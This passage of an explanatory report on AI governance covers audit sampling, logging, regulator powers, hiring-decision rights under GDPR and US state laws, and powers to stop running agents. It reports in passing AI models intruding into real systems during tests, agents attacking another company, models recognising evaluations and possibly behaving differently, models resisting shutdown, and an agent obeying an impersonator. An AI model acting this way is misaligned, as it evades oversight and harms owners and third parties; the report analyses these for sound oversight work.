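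According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains this legal effect only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and gained legal effect about three months later, on 14 October.

The standards that deal with the product itself are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 under development, but the published ones include technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability. The standard on logging and human oversight is among the drafts.

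To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that a draft may skip the final formal vote if its consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the drafters would then address any comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more about who writes the standards, since heavy industry involvement could weaken the constraints on agents. Leaving out the engineers who know how agents fail would probably make the standards worse, so preventing weak constraints depends largely on how strictly the Commission reviews the standards.

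### Logs and what they leave out

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and trace what happened. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who learns only after a year that software ranked her.

Logs can show what an agent did, unlike documents written in advance. But B holds the log and has a reason to edit it. One remedy is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. If B sends an outside auditor the last hash of each day, the auditor can detect any later change to that day's entries.

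Hashes protect the entries in a log, but they do not reveal an order that the agent placed but never logged. To find such an order, the auditor needs a second record that B does not control, such as the bank's statement for the agent's payment card. Every payment on the statement should have an entry in the log. Baker and colleagues describe a much larger version of this check, in which inspectors could compare the computing that a data centre declares with the amount its power use suggests. For the hiring agent, B could compare the number of applications its mail server received with the number the agent ranked.

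### How many records must an auditor read?

Suppose B's log holds 20,000 orders and an auditor has time for 300. Let *r* be the share of orders that break a rule. A randomly chosen order is clean with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

> 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Violation rate | Records read | Chance of finding at least one |
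|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

Detecting a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many records. By the same formula, if the auditor finds no faults in *n* records, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 therefore makes a rate above 1% unlikely, but a 1% rate across 20,000 orders would still mean 200 bad orders.

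Kolt and colleagues point out that anyone who wants an AI system to follow the law has to choose how much assurance to require, from a probability of compliance to a formal guarantee. Sampling can provide only a probability, which depends on three assumptions.

The log must be complete, because even a very large search can miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had not included. Anthropic then scanned about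 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

The sample must also be random. If B picks the 300 orders, or the auditor takes the first 300, the formula does not apply. An auditor can sensibly read all the unusual orders as well, but should report those results separately, because they are weak evidence about the ordinary ones.

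Finally, the auditor must recognise a violation when reading the record. If the auditor spots only half of them, *r* in the formula halves, and at a true rate of 1% the chance of finding at least one violation in 300 records drops from 95% to 78%. At the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance would be 34%. Some violations, such as a large order split into small ones, cannot be seen in any single record.

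Automated reviewers can read everything, so there is no need to sample, but they can still miss violations. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a model to count attempts at cheating in its tests, it checked the model against examples that people had found by hand. It still treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

### New York's compulsory audits

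New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law also requires these ratios for racial and ethnic groups, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

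In 2024 Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that they had searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the duty covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, and does not have to publish its reasoning. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish a firm that uses no such tool from one that ignores the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

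The city's own checks were not much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

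These results show that a duty to audit is hard to enforce if nobody has to declare that it applies to them. Too few bias audits became public to conclude that the audits themselves are useless. The EU AI Act partly addresses the lack of declarations by requiring a provider who claims that a listed use is exempt to register the system, although the 2026 amendment shortened the entry. Deployers such as B have no general duty to register. Complaints will not make up for this, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored anyone else.

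### What regulators can inspect and what reaches them

National authorities can demand evidence that no voluntary auditor could get. They may obtain a high-risk system's documentation, training data and test data. They may also obtain its source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough.

The European Union gave its AI Office further powers in July 2026. The office's officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office may also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data, and may appoint outside auditors to help. A company that refuses faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. With some exceptions, the office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. If developer A sold a purchasing agent built on its own model, the office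 would supervise it. Because B built the agent on A's model, a national authority supervises B's system and the Commission supervises A's model.

The Commission can also test general-purpose models itself, either when the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or by other means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest checking power in the Act, but testing A's model would not show which accounts B connected to it or whether C's approvals work.

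Authorities also need people who can use their formal powers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for, and that occasional inspections are poorly suited to systems that keep acting and changing. In the United States, the difficulty is a lack of formal powers. Perez notes that the government's early access to new models has depended on voluntary agreements with the companies, and argues that authorities and independent evaluators need access they can enforce.

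Regulators will get much of their information from incident reports. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread breach. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An order for forty unwanted chairs would not qualify. A ranking that discriminates against women might, but it can be reported only after somebody notices the pattern.

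A report is good evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of reports does little to rule out problems. In the July 2026 intrusion that Perez recounts, the AI company Hugging Face detected that it had been attacked but did not know by whom. OpenAI needed four more days to trace the attack to its own agents. Until then, Hugging Face did not know whom to complain about, and OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

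### Proving that a model is gone

Sometimes a company must prove that it has deleted data and the models built from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and accept a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

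In both cases, the evidence of deletion was a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. A better method is hard to design. A trained model is a set of files that an employee can copy in minutes. An inspector can watch a company erase the copy on its main server, but other copies may exist in a backup, on a laptop or with a contractor. The company may also have used the old model to train a new one, which would retain some of the old model's abilities. Tests can estimate from a model's answers whether it learned from particular photos, but they give a statistical clue at best.

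This is the hardest form of the problem of undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues suggest approaches that do not depend on finding the files, such as rewarding and protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. They consider these relatively simple to introduce, but admit that nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the activity and how loyal they are.

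A sworn statement works similarly. It gives a named person a strong reason not to lie and gives colleagues a specific claim to contradict, but it does not show that the files are gone. It is weakest when only two or three people know about the copy and the model is very valuable, as a face recognition model may be to a company that sells face recognition.

### Models that recognise a test

A regulator cannot wait for some failures, such as an agent helping with an attack, to show up in the logs, so evaluators test for them in advance. The test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in use.

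UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) casts doubt on this. When the institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

The model may have raised the possibility of a test and then acted as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not measure how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company examined the model's internal signals and found that they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the behaviour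 changed, or by how much.

The sampling formula shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no violations. If awareness makes no difference, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Now suppose the model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, which happens in 96% of runs. Only the other 40 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. The correct bound could be anywhere between 0.3% and 7%, and a regulator who sees only "no violations in 1,000 tests" cannot tell where.

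Evaluators cannot rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A more promising approach is to give the model the same task in versions that look more and less like a test, and measure how much the results differ. Evaluators can also use realistic material. For example, B should test its agent on last year's real requests and supplier emails, not on an offer from "Test Supplier Ltd".

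Doubts about tests make records of real use more important, but these records are also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Who should choose and pay the verifier?

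All these methods depend on someone being willing to report unfavorable findings. Local Law 144 bars anyone who helped build the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, from serving as its auditor. But the employer may still choose and pay the auditor.

Reviews of the most advanced models depend even more on the developer's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The veto is also a problem, even though Anthropic did not use it, because the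 public never sees a blocked review. METR expects different terms in future, and proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies would give outsiders more to examine.

Other proposals would have governments authorize private bodies to check compliance. In 2023 Hadfield and Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires each AI company to buy oversight from one of them. In 2025 California's Senate Bill 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Supporters of such schemes argue that specialist firms can hire engineers whom a ministry cannot afford, and can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

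The main objection is that developers would choose lenient verifiers. A verifier that often finds its clients non-compliant will have fewer clients, so lenient firms may drive out strict ones. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must hold verifiers accountable for results and withdraw licences from those that fall short.

Good evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment reported in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment does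 not show which mattered most. Measuring a chimney's smoke twice is also easier than repeating a judgment about an AI model. Even so, the results suggest that the objection is sound and that better rules on how auditors are appointed and paid can largely meet it.

The EU has adopted part of this remedy. A provider usually chooses its own notified body, but for high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need outside assessment, the Commission now entrusts the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body has to satisfy the Commission to get more of this work.

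Somebody must check the verifiers as well. Ghoroghi discusses this problem for software that would approve or block an agent's commands to a building's equipment, and argues that an imperfect check is still better than none, as an imperfect court is. That is plausible for such software but less certain for certificates, because a customer who trusts a careless verifier may take fewer precautions. A licensing authority could copy the repeat measurements in Gujarat by rereading a random sample of the records that a verifier has passed as clean. If 1% of those records contain violations, rereading 300 gives the authority a 95% chance of finding at least one.

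## What can a person demand after an AI system decides about them?

An audit may reveal that firm B's agent ranks women too low for warehouse jobs, but that does not help the one woman whom the agent turned down last week. She could want five separate things:

- **Notice:** B tells her that an AI system helped to decide.
- **Explanation:** B tells her why the decision went against her.
- **Correction:** B fixes false information about her.
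- **Human review:** somebody with the power to change the decision looks at her case again.
- **Reversal or compensation:** she gets the interview after all, or money for having lost it.

Without notice, the other four are of little use, because a person won't challenge an AI system she doesn't know about. Governments sometimes drop the notice requirement anyway. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out.

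Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a resident whom an agency fails to notify can't use the framework to enforce that duty.

Five laws offer different combinations of these entitlements:

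| Law | Who is covered | What the person gets | From | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles (EU) | Anyone significantly affected by a solely automated decision | Notice, explanation, correction, human review; compensation if a breach causes damage | May 2018 | Data protection authorities; the person, in court |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Explanation | December 2027 in practice | National authorities |
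| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Britain) | Much as under Article 22 | Much as under Article 22, but with fewer limits on making such decisions | February 2026 | The data protection regulator; the person, in court |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Anyone, job applicants included, whom a decision harms after software materially influenced it | Notice, explanation, correction; human review if commercially reasonable | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | The attorney general only |
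| Automated-decision rules (California) | Residents dealing with larger businesses whose software replaces human judgment | Notice, explanation; an opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

None of them entitles her to the job.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects.

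Firms have most reason to test the word "solely", because human involvement can take a decision outside the article. But under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, B can't escape the article just by having employee C press "confirm". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

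A solely automated decision is lawful in three cases:

1. It is necessary for a contract between the firm and the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third cases, the firm must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Other articles of the GDPR give people further rights, including access to their data, correction of errors and compensation for damage.

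In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The three cases would stay, but a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Today a firm with 400 applications can hardly call automation necessary, because C could read them in a few days. Under the proposal, C's ability to read them would no longer count against B.

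Member states seem unwilling to accept the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text dropped it. Article 22 stays as it is unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to amend it.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman in Germany failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

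The German court asked whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it is, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the lender would not know how it had been calculated.

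The ruling also applies outside credit. If B bought its ranking of applicants from a vendor and C nearly always followed it, the vendor's ranking could itself be a decision under Article 22. But the ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that follows the score in 95% of cases probably meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in 60% does.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The company that ran the check refused to explain it properly, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court asked what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires, and what happens when that information is secret.

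The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough, because she could not understand it. The firm may be able to meet this duty by telling her how much different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy case by case.

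A good explanation for the applicant might be "with a valid forklift licence you would have ranked fourth". B should test this by changing the licence date and rerunning the ranking several times, rather than by asking its agent why it ranked her low, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the ranking.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help, which Article 22 leaves out. A person can demand a clear explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article exempts critical infrastructure systems and applies only where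 other EU law does not already provide this right.

A job applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027, when the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk start to apply. The article itself seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it lies outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose dates the EU postponed. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed system helps to decide about them. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that this duty was part of the May agreement on new dates.

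Article 86 gives no right to human review. An applicant whom C genuinely rejected after reading the agent's ranking will be able to find out what part the ranking played, but the AI Act will not require B to review her application again.

### Colorado, California and Britain

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. The new law covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. Insurers that follow the state's insurance rules count as compliant, and most healthcare providers have lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

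Software counts if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people, even if it does not decide alone. A summary without a score, ranking or recommendation does not count. The employment clause covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, so the freelance designer whom C asked the agent to find would have no claim.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments on the detailed rules until 26 October. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt the final version by 1 January 2027. The August and October drafts show what the state is considering but are not binding.

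California's test is narrower. Software must "substantially replace" human decision-making for the rules to apply (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They therefore don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Many firms of B's size would be exempt.

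A covered business must give a detailed notice before it collects the data and explain its use of the software on request. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer either one if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants could do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many rejected applicants therefore cannot demand human review, and they cannot check the claim about the software that the exception depends on.

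Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced most of it in February 2026. A firm may now make solely automated decisions on almost any lawful ground, though a prohibition like the old one remains for sensitive data. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, a term ministers can define further by regulation. A rejected British applicant has much the same rights as before, but in most cases she can no longer argue that B should not have automated the decision at all.

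### A rejected applicant in the EU and in Colorado

Suppose 400 people apply for B's warehouse job. The agent misreads one woman's forklift licence as expired and ranks her 212th. C reads the top five applications, and the agent rejects the other 395.

| Stage | In the EU | In Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | B tells her that it decides automatically and explains the logic | B posts a prominent notice near the application form |
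| Rejection | Lawful only under one of the three exceptions | Lawful under SB 26-189 |
| Explanation | Within a month of her request, normally | Within 30 days of the decision, without a request |
| Correction | Within a month of her request, normally | Within 45 days, under the August draft |
| Human review | On request, if B relied on a contract or consent | On request, if commercially reasonable |
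| If B refuses | She can complain to an authority or sue | She can only complain to the attorney general |

In the EU, B has probably broken Article 22 of the GDPR before the applicant asks for anything. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automatic shortlisting, but 400 applications make a weak case for it. Consent is also a weak justification, because few applicants feel free to refuse. B may face no consequences unless somebody complains.

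In Colorado, B may automate the rejection but has to explain it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require specific reasons. "Our internal standards" would not be enough, and if an expired licence meant automatic rejection, B would have to tell the applicant so. An employer that could not accurately explain the main reasons would be in breach, which could prevent employers from using some tools at all.

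She can then correct the licence date. The statute doesn't let her correct the rank of 212, because it exempts predictions and scores, but under the draft she can have B decide again with the corrected date.

A review that is only a formality could defeat her rights at two points, the first of which is before the rejection. Suppose C clicks "confirm" on all 395 rejections in ten minutes, about a second and a half each. If that counted as human involvement, Article 22 would not apply, and B's sham review would deprive her of the right to a real one. Under the guidelines it does not count, but she cannot see how long C took, so she needs an authority or a court to ask for the log.

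The clicks would not help B in Colorado, where it is enough that the software influenced the decision. The October draft goes further, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission. The draft would presume influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

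That is true, but B can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. B has that evidence and the applicant does not, so it seems fair to make B produce it. An employer whose staff write down their own view before they see the ranking should have little trouble rebutting the presumption.

The second point comes after she asks for a review. C opens her record, sees "212th, licence expired" and confirms the rejection without looking at the licence. She gets a letter, but the error remains. Colorado's statute forbids this by requiring that the reviewer have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained for the task and not "default to the system output". Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override, which leaves out the other two conditions, the ones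 that matter most here.

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) would also require, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The firm would have to protect reviewers from retaliation, and reviewers could not use automated decision tools for the review. These conditions are sensible because overseers often approve what a machine proposes.

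The draft also gives a less reassuring example, in which a shop refuses a customer a store card and the reviewer checks only that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. The draft treats this as a meaningful review. A reviewer who made a similar check at B would find that the agent correctly rejected everyone with an expired licence, but would miss that hers was valid. She should therefore send a copy of the licence with her request, because the draft says reviewers should consider new evidence when the software lacked something important.

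B could still refuse a review because of the cost. The draft would require B to prove that a review is not commercially reasonable, based on the harm, the firm's size, the expense and other factors. It presumes that a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Being denied one warehouse job probably does not qualify, but reading one licence costs little.

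Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If B fills the job after ten days, an explanation on day 30 comes too late. The August draft would suspend a decision during correction "where possible", but B can hardly suspend a rejection once someone else has the job. An employer that wanted the review to matter would send its reasons at once and wait a week before making an offer.

### Few people appeal

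Few figures show how often people use these rights. Health insurance offers a rough comparison, although people as well as software make the refusals. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients in private Medicare plans appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

Both sides can use these numbers. Most people who appeal win, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But suppose B's agent wrongly rejects 100 people over a year because it misreads their licences. At the same rates, about 12 would appeal and ten would win, leaving 90 wrongly rejected. Patients also have more at stake than most job applicants, who may apply elsewhere instead of appealing.

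An applicant who sees only her own score also cannot tell that the agent marks down everyone who took parental leave. Liberties, a campaign group, cites the Dutch welfare scandal in its criticism of the EU reform. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its risk models used nationality as a factor. A right to review achieves little if the reviewer applies the same bad rule. Many of the parents appealed, but for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh reading of the law.

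Supporters of individual rights can reply that the two rulings on credit scores each began with one person who wanted an explanation, and bind every firm in the EU. Individuals also know things that no auditor would find, such as the real expiry date of a forklift licence. These are good reasons to keep the rights, but they do not answer the objection about the other 90.

They need someone who can act for all of them. In the EU, a data protection authority can order B to change its system, and qualified consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group. Colorado's new law relies on the attorney general to enforce it. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the firm 60 days to fix it before suing. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an employee. That will not pay for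 many investigations of hiring software, but victims of discrimination can still sue under older laws.

Counting appeals would make them more useful. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on lawsuits and on the time given to firms to fix violations, but the statute does not require figures on how many people requested a review or won one. A firm that reverses eight of its first ten contested rejections probably has a faulty system. B could be required to report its reversal rate and, whenever a reversal reveals a cause that may have affected other applicants, to recheck their applications too. In the licence example, one successful appeal would then help all 100 people.

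## Who may stop a running AI system?

A successful appeal gives one applicant her interview, but firm B's agent will keep misreading licences until somebody repairs it or switches it off. Employee C can close the program on the office computer, but that may not stop everything the agent has started. Few laws specify who else can order a stop or who decides when the agent may run again.

### Four questions about a stop

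Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, treats stopping as an institutional practice and not just a technical feature. A rule on stopping has to answer four questions:

- **What can be interrupted?** C can close the agent's program, but an order that seller D has accepted still stands.
- **Who may interrupt it?** B's policy might allow C to do so, or only the IT department.
- **On what evidence?** One odd invoice might be enough, or B might want proof of a loss.
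- **Whose knowledge counts?** The accounts clerk may notice the trouble first, and somebody has to be obliged to act on her report.

An escalator is the easy case because anyone can see the danger and press the stop button, but riders don't always do so. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then urged riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. But a needless emergency stop can make riders fall, which is why Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its buttons.

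Stopping a chemical plant suddenly can be dangerous because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. California requires oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule draws on what every worker sees, but it still depends on somebody understanding the warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff mistook several alarms for a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers.

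A stopped train is a hazard to the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to go back three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail, which warned the next driver with a bang. Today, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. A stopped train can also roll away. In 2013, firefighters dealing with an engine fire on a parked oil train in Quebec shut off the locomotive that kept its air brakes working. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

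### Six places to stop an agent

An AI agent can have all of these problems at once. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, but halting it at any one of them would not stop everything.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer A | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools, such as supplier accounts | B | The program, which may try another tool |
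| The server that runs the agent's program | B or its cloud company | A copy that somebody starts elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | A | The program, with requests already on their way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Orders already placed |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Orders already placed, possibly without the logs |

C cannot reach most of these places. A can switch off the model but has no access to B's supplier accounts, while B can close those accounts but cannot switch off the model. In experiments, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, so stopping an agent should rely on controls it cannot change, such as B's power to cancel the agent's credentials.

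Agents can also be too obedient. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who is giving it.

### Which stop powers are binding?

| Provision | Who can act, and when | What it reaches | Status on 5 December 2026 |
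|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's overseer, when they judge it necessary | One high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk | Its own use of a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission, at its discretion | A general-purpose model's availability on the EU market | In force since 2 August 2026 |
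| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | AI technology and services in operation | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The competent state agency, when necessary after a serious incident; developers and providers must also act | The system itself | In force since 1 March 2026 |

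Article 14 requires the provider to build in a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. For B's hiring agent, it might mean that no more rejection letters go out and the applications are intact. This duty does not cover its chair orders.

The duty to suspend in Article 26 depends on B's own judgment of the risk, and B loses a useful tool if it decides that the risk is real. The duty also covers only B's use. If a vendor had sold the same hiring agent to 50 firms, the other 49 could keep using it until they or the vendor acted.

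No public authority may press the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can stop a dangerous system indirectly by ordering its recall, which the Act defines to include disabling its use. But they may give the operator up to 15 working days to comply, which is too slow for an emergency.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models is stronger but much less targeted. Under the Act, the Commission can "request" that a provider withdraw a model, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. If A's model helped people attack power stations and the Commission had it withdrawn, B's chair orders could stop too.

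South Korea's power to request a shutdown is the closest to an emergency stop. A firm that receives a request must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that firms build in a shutdown function, so a firm that receives a request may not have one. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency head has it and no institution exists to coordinate them.

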